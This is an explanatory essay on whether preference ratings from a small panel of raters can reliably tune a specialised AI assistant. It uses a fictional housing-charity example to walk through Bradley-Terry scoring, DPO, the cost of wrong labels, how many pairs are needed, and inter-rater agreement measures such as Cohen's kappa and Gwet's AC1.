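# How reliable and valid are preference ratings from a small panel for tuning a specialised AI assistant?

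## What is a small-panel preference rating, and what is it used for?

A preference rating is one person's judgement of which response from an AI system is better, or of how good a single response is. Developers rely on such ratings because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one. The large AI companies buy ratings in bulk from specialist vendors. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models this way, puts one of the smaller contracts at about $500,000. A team that builds an assistant for a single job rarely has that much money, so it asks a few colleagues or users for ratings instead. A small panel is a group like this, of roughly two to twenty people. Each member is a rater, and an item is the response, or the pair of responses to the same prompt, that a rater judges.

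In a fictional example, a housing charity's caseworkers use an AI assistant when they advise tenants about benefits. A caseworker types in a client's question, and the assistant drafts an explanation of the rules. The charity has a new version of the assistant with rewritten instructions, and its manager wants to know whether to switch. Five caseworkers, two who answer the phone line and three who prepare appeals against benefit decisions, compare the old and new versions on 60 questions that clients have asked. For each question, they see both answers side by side, without knowing which version wrote which, and click on the better one. This gives 300 preference ratings across 60 items. The caseworkers prefer the new version in 180 of the 300 comparisons, so its win rate (the share of comparisons in which raters prefer it) is 60%. The manager now faces a common problem, because whether 60%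 is a reason to switch depends on what the ratings measured.

### Why there are so few raters

A specialised assistant is usually a general language model adapted to one job. *Decoding large language models for radiology* (Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual ways to adapt one. A team can write instructions and examples into the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. It can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on material from the field and so changing its internal weights. Or it can have the system look up relevant documents and give them to the model with the question. The charity's assistant might well combine instructions with a look-up in the charity's guidance notes.

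The narrower the job, the fewer people can judge the answers. To spot that an explanation of a benefit rule has left out an exception, a rater has to know the exception, and people who do generally have a full caseload already. Citizens Advice in Greater Manchester built an assistant of this kind, called Caddy. According to SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), supervisors review every draft before it reaches an adviser. Stanford Justice Innovation's account of the project describes a shortage of experienced supervisors as a bottleneck in the advice service, so the best-qualified raters are the people whose workload Caddy is meant to reduce. In radiology, too, Vahdati and colleagues write that the need for so much feedback from radiologists has held back training on human preferences.

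Expert time is also expensive. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers spent about 242 hours judging answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers valued this time at $48,500, although many of the hours were pro bono.

### The forms a rating takes

The caseworkers' click is the simplest form of preference rating, a choice between two answers. It records only which answer the caseworker prefers, and as Lambert points out, both may be wrong. Its main advantage is that people can do it quickly and fairly well. Yang and colleagues had the model Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three deliberately different levels of quality. When lawyers chose between two answers, they picked the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. When they scored answers one by one against a list of criteria (a rubric), the higher-level answer scored better only 54.2% of the time, where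 guessing would give 50%. A choice took a median of 1.9 minutes and a rubric score 4.7. At that pace each caseworker would need about two hours for 60 choices and more than nine to score all 120 answers, though an explanation of a benefit rule is quicker to read than most legal work. The better answers in the lawyers' test were also mostly longer, and a follow-up with 300 comparisons suggested that about two-thirds of the advantage over guessing was associated with length.

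A choice between two answers doesn't record how much better the winner was. Suppose the new version wins two questions because its wording is smoother and loses a third because it gives a tenant the wrong deadline for an appeal. The tally is two to one in its favour. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no training procedure that uses only such choices can be relied on to find the model its developer would most prefer, because the choices carry no information about how to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another. The paper proposes asking raters how much they would pay to swap the worse answer for the better one. Five raters did this for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that it took them only 6–10% longer than plain choices.

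A milder remedy is to let raters choose from graded options such as "much better", "slightly better" and "tie". Developers often discard the grades later. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale of this kind, then reduced each rating to a win or loss before training.

Ranking extends the choice from two answers to several. A caseworker who ranks four answers in effect makes six pairwise choices while reading only four texts. The ranking still doesn't record how much better the caseworker found one answer than another, or why.

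When raters score answers, say from 1 to 5, they rate each answer separately. Scores can therefore show that two answers both deserved a 2, which a choice or ranking can't. But one caseworker's 3 is another's 4, so an average mixes the quality of the answers with the habits of the raters. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured the effect of this using Chinese paintings instead of AI answers. They took 150 paintings in three categories and had five experts per category both score and compare them. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from choices (0.795, on a statistic where 1 means identical rankings) than when they came from scores (0.697). But the choices gave no fixed scale, so Zhao and colleagues took the order from the choices and used the scores on which the experts agreed to place that order on the 1–5 scale. A panel of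 five could do the same with an assistant's answers, but they would have to both score and compare them.

Scores and choices can also disagree. In an early test, *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), raters scored answers both singly and in pairs, and the two sets of scores were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper attributes this to people attending to different qualities when they see two answers side by side. If that is right, what a rating measures depends partly on its format.

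In the last form, which hardly resembles a rating, the rater corrects the draft. An edited answer is the richest record because it contains the improvement itself, but it is also ambiguous, since a busy user may fix one sentence and leave the rest. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) therefore treats an edit in two ways, either as a sample of the answer the user wanted or only as evidence that the edited text is better than the draft.

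Edits bring in outside knowledge too. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 patient encounters where an AI product drafted the clinical note and a clinician edited it. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that the model's source material doesn't support. The clinician may have seen a later lab result or remembered a conversation. A caseworker does the same when she adds "since your landlord has already served notice" after talking to the client. The addition is true, but an assistant that learns from it may learn to make up circumstances. When Jeong and colleagues trained small open models (4 to 8 billion parameters) on raw simulated edits, unsupported content increased. Filtering out unsupported changes and those that reflected one clinician's personal style kept most of the benefit of training on edits and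 largely avoided the increase in unsupported content.

### What teams do with the ratings

A team can use ratings to train the assistant, to choose between responses or versions, or to tell other people how good the assistant is. Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025), in *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, used them for all three in a university probability course, which ran once with 15 teaching assistants and once with 13. The teaching assistants received two AI drafts of feedback on each student's work and could send one, edit it or write something else, so every rating also determined what a student would read. After each assignment, the researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on those decisions by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on preferred and rejected responses. Later, 10 current or former course staff judged 60 pairs each without knowing which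 model had written which response. They preferred the trained model's feedback in 56.8% of pairs and GPT-4o's in 40.2%, and found neither fit for students in the remaining 3%.

The caseworkers' 300 ratings could serve any of these purposes, but not all of them together. If the charity trains the assistant on the 60 questions and then tests it on the same 60, the win rate will overstate how good the assistant is. Woodrow and colleagues avoided this by testing their model on student work that they had not used to train it.

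Choosing a version and reporting on its quality also require different information. The manager choosing a version only needs to know which is better. A funder who asks whether the assistant is fit for use needs to know how good it is, and a 60% preference over a poor predecessor does not show that. In the course, for example, the teaching assistants wrote their own feedback between 49% and 71% of the time in the four rounds of grading that ran without technical faults. If the software had forced them to choose a draft, it would have recorded a winner each time without showing that they wanted neither.

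### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which the ratings would be the same with other raters or on another occasion. Validity is the extent to which they measure the quality the team thinks they measure. The charity could easily test one part of reliability by repeating ten of the 60 questions a week later and checking how often each caseworker makes the same choice. It could also measure how often the five caseworkers agree with one another, using a statistic that accounts for agreement by chance. Neither check would show that the ratings measure the intended quality.

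Suppose the government shortened the deadline for challenging a benefit decision last Monday, and none of the five caseworkers has seen the notice. The new version of the assistant looks up the rule and gives the new deadline, while the old version gives the old one. All five caseworkers firmly prefer the old version's answer, and five colleagues from the next office would do the same. The panel is wrong on that item even though its reliability is perfect. If the charity trains on the rating, it teaches the assistant the old deadline, which will make tenants lose their appeals. Yang and colleagues point out that high agreement does not guarantee that raters are tracking the quality of interest, since they may all be responding to the same surface feature. Raters can also agree because they share a gap in knowledge, as they do here.

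Suppose a tenant two months behind with the rent asks whether any benefit can cover the arrears. One correct answer names the form to send today and the number to ring, and another sets out every condition and exception. The two caseworkers from the phone line choose the short answer, because a frightened caller can act on it. The three who prepare appeals choose the long one, because they have seen claims fail on an exception that nobody mentioned. Each caseworker could defend their choice and would make it again next week, but a manager who saw only the three-to-two split might put it down to carelessness.

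Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate this problem with the word "helpful", which one rater may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. They add that a repeat test will not reveal the problem, because a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look consistent while measuring something other than what the team intended. In the charity's case, the fault lies in the question, because caseworkers were asked "Which is better?" without being told for whom, and each had to decide.

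### Three claims a rating may have to support

When the manager reports that the new version won 60% of comparisons, listeners can hear three different claims.

The most modest claim is that this panel prefers it. The ratings establish this directly, but only for these five people and 60 questions. If these five are the only people at the charity who will use the assistant, and the aim is to produce drafts they would rather start from, their preference is most of what matters, at least for style and layout.

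A bolder claim is that other caseworkers, across the charity or across the country, would prefer it too. This treats the five as a sample, so it matters how the manager picked them. Five volunteers from one office may share a trainer, a house style and a type of client. The claim also means something different if it is about the tenants who eventually read the advice rather than about caseworkers.

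Preferences alone cannot show that the answers are correct and useful, however many raters are added. Correctness needs a check against the regulations, and usefulness needs some evidence of what happened next, such as whether the tenant sent the right form in time. Woodrow and colleagues acknowledge that their study shows which feedback course staff preferred, and that they did not measure whether students learned more from it. British government teams also treat these questions separately. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) covers two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked an assistant about tax, benefits and visas, and lists accuracy and user trust as separate measures. For a tool that helps council housing officers, MHCLG Digital's *Cutting admin not corners* (2026) defines accuracy by whether an output is grounded in the source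 material, which cannot be judged from whether an officer likes the output.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) explains why a team should decide what it will claim the ratings show before it recruits raters. Raters who give evidence about facts need expertise, and when they disagree, at least one of them is probably mistaken. If they give evidence about what a community prefers, they need to be representative of it, and their disagreement is part of the finding. Raters may also stand in for the designers by applying the designers' standards to cases the designers don't have time to judge, in which case the designers may overrule them at will.

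The wording of the question should follow from that decision. Coyne's examples include "Which best fits company policy?" for raters who stand in for the designers, and a question that begins "Given what you know" for raters chosen for their own knowledge. The charity's caseworkers saw only "Which is better?", so each of them could have answered either on the designers' behalf or from their own knowledge.

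## How do a few people's ratings change an assistant?

The caseworkers' 300 ratings can change the charity's assistant in two ways. The manager can use them once, to decide between the old version and the new one, or a developer can train the assistant on them. Training makes each rating more useful because it also influences answers to questions that no caseworker has rated, but mistakes in the ratings affect those answers too.

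### Choosing a version by win rate

The simplest way to use the ratings is to choose between sets of instructions without changing the model. The charity writes two or four sets, runs the same 60 questions through the model with each, and keeps the set with the highest win rate. This works with any model, including one the charity rents from a commercial provider and cannot train, and the manager can reverse the decision in a minute. But it uses 300 ratings to make a single decision, and the assistant can only be as good as the best set of instructions someone wrote.

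Random careless clicks shrink the better version's lead but, on average, don't reverse it. Suppose the new version would win 60% of comparisons if everyone clicked carefully, but a random fifth of the clicks are wrong. It keeps four-fifths of its 60% and gains a fifth of the other 40%, for a total of 56%. If two-fifths of the clicks are wrong, it gets 52%. Smaller leads are harder to detect. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) analysed large sets of human preferences about chat, images and code, and found that most comparisons had margins so small that confirming them would take far more judgements than teams usually collect. Choosing the top scorer among several versions adds another error, because the winner's score is partly luck.

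### Turning ratings into a score

Before ratings can affect answers that nobody has rated, a developer has to turn them into something that applies to new text. The usual tool is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

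P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a single answer's score has no meaning on its own.

A developer can also use the formula to estimate the gap between two answers' scores from the votes. If four of the five caseworkers prefer A, the gap that fits best is ln 4, or 1.39. A three-to-two split, like the one over the tenant in arrears, gives 0.41. The formula would record that split as a slight preference for the long answer, without showing that phone staff and appeals staff wanted different things. A unanimous vote has no best-fitting gap, because the fit keeps improving as the gap grows. Five votes on one pair can establish which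 answer this panel prefers, but they give little information about the size of the gap.

A reward model extends these scores to unseen answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method. The developer takes a language model and adds a layer that outputs a single number instead of the next word. For each rated pair, the model scores both answers, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss −ln σ(r_winner − r_loser), which is small when the winner scores well above the loser. What the model learns depends on how the winners differ from the losers. With only 60 questions, mentioning the exceptions, being longer and having more headings might each explain the caseworkers' choices equally well.

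The trained reward model can then filter the assistant's answers, a method called best-of-n selection. For each client's question, the assistant drafts several answers, say 20, and the caseworker sees only the one with the highest score. This leaves the assistant's weights unchanged but requires 20 drafts for every answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, using Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and a reward model trained on HH, Anthropic's public set of people's choices between chatbot replies. GPT-5, as judge, chose the highest-scoring of 20 answers over the model's ordinary reply in 80.0% of comparisons.

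Alternatively, the developer can train the assistant itself to write answers that score highly, which is the reinforcement learning step in "reinforcement learning from human feedback". The assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training maximises the average score minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the assistant's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. It matters because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from.

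If a developer pushes either method too far, the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers stalls or falls, because the search starts to find answers that the reward model scores too highly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) analyse this problem in a mathematical model and find that the distance tuning can safely move an assistant from its original version grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A charity with 300 ratings would therefore be wise to choose among a handful of drafts instead of thousands, and to keep the penalty high.

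### Direct preference optimisation: one pair worked through

DPO does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reinforcement learning problem above has an exact solution, and that they could rearrange it to express an answer's score through the assistant's own probabilities. The score is β times the logarithm of a ratio: how likely the assistant is to write the answer now, divided by how likely the original model was to write it. (There is one more term, but it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels.) Putting these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss:

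loss = −ln σ(β × [log-ratio of the winner − log-ratio of the loser])

Suppose the caseworkers preferred answer A to answer B. Partway through training, the assistant is 7.4 times as likely as the original model to write A (a log-ratio of +2) and 0.37 times as likely to write B (a log-ratio of −1). With β at 0.1, a common setting, the margin between the two answers is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. That margin implies a 57.4% chance that a rater prefers A, which gives a loss of 0.554.

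The next training step makes A more likely and B less likely. The size of the step depends on a weight, which is the probability that the assistant's current scores give to the wrong order, here 1 − 0.574 = 0.426. When training begins, every log-ratio is zero, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair's weight falls as the assistant's scores come to match its label, so training concentrates on the pairs the assistant still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

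Suppose the caseworker meant to choose A but clicked B. The margin becomes −0.3, the loss rises to 0.854 and the weight rises from 0.426 to 0.574. The step now goes in the wrong direction and is about a third larger than the correct one would have been. Further training makes the imbalance worse. If other, correctly labelled pairs have taught the assistant to favour answers like A by a margin of 3, the wrong label on this pair has a weight of 0.95, compared with only 0.05 for a correct label.

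If one pair in a set of 100,000 is labelled wrongly, hundreds of other pairs may concern the same kind of question and offset the error. The charity's 60 questions might include only one about appeal deadlines, and if its label is wrong, no other pair will offset it.

DPO also works on whole answers, so if the answer raters prefer is clear and kind but gives the wrong office address, training makes the wrong address more likely too.

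### How much wrong labels cost

Wang and colleagues tested how wrong labels affect training by reversing some on purpose. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with ordinary DPO on the HH data, and GPT-5 compared its replies with those of the same model before preference training. The trained model won 85.4% of comparisons with the original labels, 80.4% when a random 20% of the labels were reversed, and 69.8% when 40% were. On a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the figures were 72.2%, 64.6% and 56.1%. Reward models also got worse. In the worst case, the best-of-20 picks of a reward model trained with Qwen-3-1.7B won 63.4% of the time with the original labels and 43.9% with 40% reversed, which is worse than no selection. The original labels weren't free of errors either, as Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 20–40% of the pairs in real preference datasets are noisy.

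The proposed remedy is a different loss, which reduces the weight of any pair whose label strongly contradicts what the assistant has learned from the others. It requires the developer to guess what share of the labels is wrong. If the guess is 20%, the formula gives the mislabelled pair with a margin of −3 a weight of 0.12 instead of 0.95. On the HH data with 40% of labels reversed, Llama-3.2-3B trained with this loss won 85.6% of comparisons, about the same as with ordinary DPO on the original labels.

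A specialist panel should be careful with this formula, because the one caseworker who knows about an obscure exemption may give a label that contradicts all the others, and the formula would treat it as an accidental click. The formula also assumes that each pair has a single right answer, which the example of the tenant in arrears shows isn't always true.

The kind of error may matter as much as the number. In one set of runs by Aouad and colleagues, 33.6% of the labels were wrong, yet more data improved the results along much the same curve as with perfect labels. They generated the errors with the Bradley-Terry formula, which mostly reverses pairs whose answers are almost equally good. Wang and colleagues reversed pairs at random, however obvious the better answer was. The two experiments differ in other ways, but it makes sense that random errors between similarly good answers do little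 harm. The caseworkers who all missed the new appeal deadline would do more harm, because their error is large and always in the same direction.

Checking suspect labels can be worth the time. *RLTHF* (2025) used a model to identify labels that looked wrong in two public datasets, 25% of one and 20% of the other, and reversed them. DPO on the altered labels gave win rates of 55.7% and 60.2% over the supervised model, both higher than with the original labels. A small panel can more safely send the suspect pairs back to its raters instead of reversing their labels automatically. Rechecking a quarter of the charity's questions, 15 in all, would take each caseworker about half an hour at the pace of the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study.

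### A course that trained on its staff's choices

In the probability course that Woodrow and colleagues studied, a panel of teaching assistants produced the preference pairs for DPO as they graded. When a teaching assistant sent one of the two AI drafts unchanged, that draft became the winner and the other the loser. When they edited a draft or wrote their own feedback, their text became the winner over both drafts, which made two pairs. An average round of grading produced 1,408 training examples, and training on them took about seven hours on three graphics cards.

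The rule about edits strongly affects what the model learns from. In the first round, the teaching assistants wrote their own feedback for 71.2% of student answers. Every 100 answers therefore produced 142 pairs in which a human text was preferred to an AI draft, and at most 29 in which one AI draft was preferred to another. So at least 83% of the pairs taught the model how the staff write, and the rest recorded a choice between two drafts. A charity that collected only clicks would give its model much less to learn from.

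Edited drafts are especially useful for DPO. The original and edited texts are identical up to the first change, so the shared opening adds the same amount to both log-ratios and cancels out. The training step then acts on the text from the rater's first change onward.

The model for the first round had only had supervised training on feedback from earlier terms. From the second round onwards it had also had DPO. The staff's choices were as follows:

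| Round | Term | Trained model's draft | GPT-4o's draft | Staff's own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before DPO) | first | 12.5% | 16.3% | 71.2% |
| 2 | first | 29.7% | 21.1% | 49.2% |
| 3 | second | 16.3% | 14.8% | 68.9% |
| 5 | second | 27.5% | 13.8% | 58.7% |

Round 4 is missing because a formatting bug hid the students' equations from the models, and the researchers had preference data for only two problems.

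When staff sent a draft, they chose the trained model's 43% of the time in round 1, and 58%, 52% and 67% of the time in the next three rounds. These figures may not show steady improvement. A single teaching assistant graded each problem, and each assignment had two to four problems, so the figures for a round may reflect the tastes of two to four people. Both the people and the problems also changed from round to round.

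The trained model won the blind test by 56.8% to 40.2%. This test is better evidence because all ten evaluators judged feedback on the same three problems. The result was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007), but it comes from fewer than 600 judgements, because some of each evaluator's 60 pairs compared GPT-4o with the supervised model.

Those other pairs help separate the effect of DPO from that of supervised training. The evaluators rated every piece of feedback for insight from 1 to 5. The DPO model averaged 3.13, the supervised model 2.82 and GPT-4o 2.79. The supervised model scored about the same as GPT-4o, so preference training accounts for most of the DPO model's advantage over GPT-4o. Feedback from all three was about equally natural to read. Evaluators who preferred the DPO model said its feedback was more specific and encouraging, while those who preferred GPT-4o liked its brevity.

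Woodrow and colleagues also had GPT-4o score feedback automatically from 0 to 1 against a published list of criteria. The DPO model beat GPT-4o on correctness (0.932 to 0.862), positive tone (0.989 to 0.905), overall score (0.724 to 0.664) and, narrowly, not giving away the answer (0.980 to 0.973). It did worse on suggesting improvements (0.163 to 0.229). The staff's own feedback scored 0.321 on suggestions, so the model had not learned one of the traits that most distinguished their feedback. Overall, the staff's feedback scored 0.682, below the DPO model's, even though the staff often chose to write their own. In a second automated check, which the researchers designed themselves, GPT-4o's feedback was 7 times as likely as the DPO model's to be inaccurate and 8.7 times as likely to be unhelpful.

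The DPO model's role limited what the ratings could have taught it. In this course, GPT-4o first listed what was right and wrong in a student's work, as a separate step. The DPO model then had to turn that list into good feedback. The study did not measure the feedback's effect on learning.

### When preference training adds to supervised training

Supervised training needs only good answers, and most organisations have some already. The charity could train on its file of past advice letters without asking anybody to rate anything. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, tested how much DPO adds on top. They gave two small open models, Llama3 8B and Mistral 7B, supervised training on several medical tasks, then DPO on the same examples together with "rejected" answers. The results for Llama3 8B were:

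| Task | Training examples | Before training | After supervised training | After DPO as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying urinary infections (F1) | 300 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Diagnosis and treatment questions (accuracy) | 4,095 | 7% | 28% | 36% |
| Summarising hospital notes (score out of 5) | 4,500 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 |
| Deciding who answers a patient's message (F1) | 1,300 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
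| Deciding whether a message is urgent (F1) | 1,300 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern, except that DPO did not improve its judgement of urgency.

The infection task has a clear rule: the patient must have both white cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. Three hundred good examples were enough to teach it, and DPO added nothing. Sorting messages is harder to reduce to a rule, and training on wrong answers alongside good ones helped a lot. Savage and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that supervised training strengthens simple word associations, while seeing good and bad answers together lets a model learn subtler patterns. DPO took roughly two to four times as much computing as supervised training, but at this scale 1,000 steps of the infection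 task still took only 50 minutes, compared with 20 for supervised training.

No panel chose between answers in this study. For the diagnosis questions, the rejected answer was a wrong option from a medical exam. For the messages, it was any label other than the one a single physician had assigned. The rejected summaries came from Llama 2, an older, weaker model. GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and marked the results, which may have favoured models that learned to write like GPT-4.

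So the gains show what a model can learn from answers known to be worse. But a losing answer in the charity's ratings may be correct. When the appeals staff outvote the phone staff three to two, DPO makes the model less likely to give a good short answer. The charity would come closer to Savage and colleagues' conditions if it trained only on pairs in which the losing answer contains an error that a caseworker can point to.

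### How many pairs does it take?

Recent studies disagree on the minimum number of preference pairs needed, though most find that adding more soon brings little improvement. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with ordinary DPO on 1% and then 10% of three datasets. Going from 611 general pairs to 6,113 raised the win rate on an automated test by about one percentage point for both models, from 17.0% to 18.0% and from 12.1% to 13.0%. Going from 125 business pairs to 1,255 also added one point for each model. Going from 1,093 medical pairs to 10,935 had a larger effect, raising one model from 8.7% to 11.2% and the other from 2.6% to 7.8%. The test used general questions, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, so it could easily have missed improvements in business or medical knowledge.

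Results at the charity's scale are discouraging. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, trained a small model to write sonnets and measured how closely its output matched real ones. The supervised model scored between 41 and 42. DPO with 97 pairs added 0.19 points, and 65 pairs on fresh prompts added 0.28, but the gain disappeared with 325 pairs made from the same 65 prompts. Repeating the same prompts with slightly different losing answers gave the model nothing new to learn. The charity's 300 ratings have the same weakness, since they cover only 60 questions.

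Returns diminish as the number of comparisons grows. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025), models trained by DPO on 5,000, 15,000 and 20,000 pairs scored 80.6, 80.9 and 80.3 on one measure of following instructions. Aouad and colleagues fitted a curve to a similar levelling-off, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices, then used them for best-of-n selection on 128 new prompts. The best achievable gain rose in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root increases by only 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55, when the number of comparisons grows 500-fold from 600 to 300,000.

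The curve is a poor guide to the smallest sets. Each prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the set of 600 covered only two prompts, and training on it took a single step. A panel that spread 600 comparisons over 600 questions might get different results.

A team can also get more out of each pair by choosing pairs with a clear contrast. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) trained reward models on top of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using another reward model's preferences as the labels. A reward model trained on 2,048 pairs in which the winner was the best of 16 candidates was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs in which the winner was the better of two. When pairs were few, it also helped to pair the best candidate with the worst instead of a random one. Finding the best of 16 would be a lot of work for a panel, because a caseworker would have to read 16 explanations of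 the same benefit rule. An automated score could narrow the candidates first, but it might keep the wrong ones.

Unrated text can make up for some of the missing ratings. Lee and colleagues trained a model on a few rated pairs, found the cutoff score that best separated winners from losers, and used it to sort unrated answers into probable winners and losers. They gave these answers more influence as training went on. With 611 pairs and about 20,800 unrated answers, Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 26.7%, compared with 18.0% for ordinary DPO on ten times as many pairs. Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, labelled extra pairs with crude rules such as "the longer answer wins". This too helped most when the original set was small. But the length rule agreed with people's actual choices in only 52% of the HH pairs where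 it applied, and an assistant trained on such labels could just learn to write longer answers.

The charity's 60 questions are enough to compare two versions of the assistant but probably too few for DPO. If it wants to train the assistant later, its caseworkers would do better to rate answers to new questions than to rate the same 60 again. It would also help to save the corrections they already make to the assistant's drafts.

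## How closely do raters agree, and how is agreement measured?

The charity's 60% win rate pools the choices of five caseworkers. The manager can trust it more if the five mostly chose the same answers, because another rater would then probably choose much the same ones, and the result would depend less on who was on the panel. Researchers measure agreement in several ways, and the same ratings can show almost perfect agreement on one measure and agreement close to chance on another.

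### Percentage agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters gave the same rating. For a larger panel, researchers usually average it over every pair of raters. Five caseworkers choosing between two answers form ten pairs. All ten pairs agree if the vote is unanimous, six agree if it splits four to one, and four agree if it splits three to two. Agreement on a question therefore can't fall below 40%, and it would average 50% if all five chose by tossing a coin.

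Early figures from AI training look modest against that baseline. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowd workers about 63% of the time, and that OpenAI's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Both figures date from 2022 and concern models far weaker than today's. If raters would agree 50% of the time by chance, 63% is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and 73% is a little under halfway.

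### Cohen's kappa, worked through

Cohen's kappa turns that comparison with chance into a formula. It applies to two raters who sort the same items into categories:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and the amount of agreement that chance would produce gives 0. Suppose that one caseworker from the phone line and one who prepares appeals made these choices on the 60 questions:

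| | Appeals caseworker chose new | Appeals caseworker chose old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone caseworker chose new | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Phone caseworker chose old | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The two caseworkers agreed on 24 + 18 = 42 questions, or 70%. Chance agreement depends only on how often each caseworker chose each version. The phone caseworker chose the new version 60% of the time and the appeals caseworker 50% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose the new version on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of questions and the old one on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

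Papers often label these numbers using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, where 0.40 is the top of "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". The labels are conventions, so a team can't tell from them whether the agreement is good enough for its decision.

Ordinary kappa treats every mismatch alike, which is too harsh for graded ratings, where a 4 and a 5 nearly agree. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With the common quadratic weights, a one-point gap on a five-point scale counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point gap. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, used weighted kappa to measure agreement between two doctors who graded 240 chatbot answers on a scale from no disclaimer to an urgent referral. The doctors and their instructions stayed the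 same, but kappa was 0.756 on answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, 0.714 on Grok 3's and 0.583 on Claude Sonnet 4's. With 60 answers per model, chance may explain part of the spread, but kappa always depends on the items as well as the raters.

Agreement also depends on what the raters are judging. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated the emotional support in 60 AI replies on three criteria. Weighted kappa was 0.80 for "Soothe", 0.69 for "Reframe" and 0.40 for "Endorse". The 95% confidence interval for "Endorse" ran from 0.04 to 0.64, so the charity's 60 items may be too few to tell poor agreement from good.

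### When agreement is high and kappa is low

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged the individual criticisms in reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. People wrote some of the reviews, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the rest. For 27 of the papers, two scientists judged the same criticisms independently. They agreed on whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated for 84.7% of 568 human-written criticisms. Kappa was 0.12, which counts as "slight" agreement.

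The reason is that the scientists marked nearly all the criticisms correct. If the two scientists rejected about the same share, the published figures give a rough estimate that, out of every 100 criticisms, both accepted about 83, both rejected about 2, and they split on the other 15. Each therefore accepted about 90%, and two people who accept 90% at random will agree about 83% of the time. The scientists agreed about 85% of the time, which is 2 percentage points above chance out of a possible 17.

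*PairPref* (2026) contains an extreme case. Two people checked 200 pairs of test materials. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was exactly 0.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and Kim and colleagues responded by reporting Gwet's AC1 as their main statistic. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two categories, chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the raters put in one of the categories. It is 50% when the categories are equally common and shrinks as one becomes more common than the other, on the reasoning that people who mark almost everything correct are mostly not guessing. With π at about 0.90, chance agreement is 17%, and AC1 is (0.847 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17), or about 0.81, which is usually labelled "almost perfect". The manager could use either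 statistic for the two caseworkers, whose choices were fairly balanced, since AC1 is 0.41 and kappa is 0.40.

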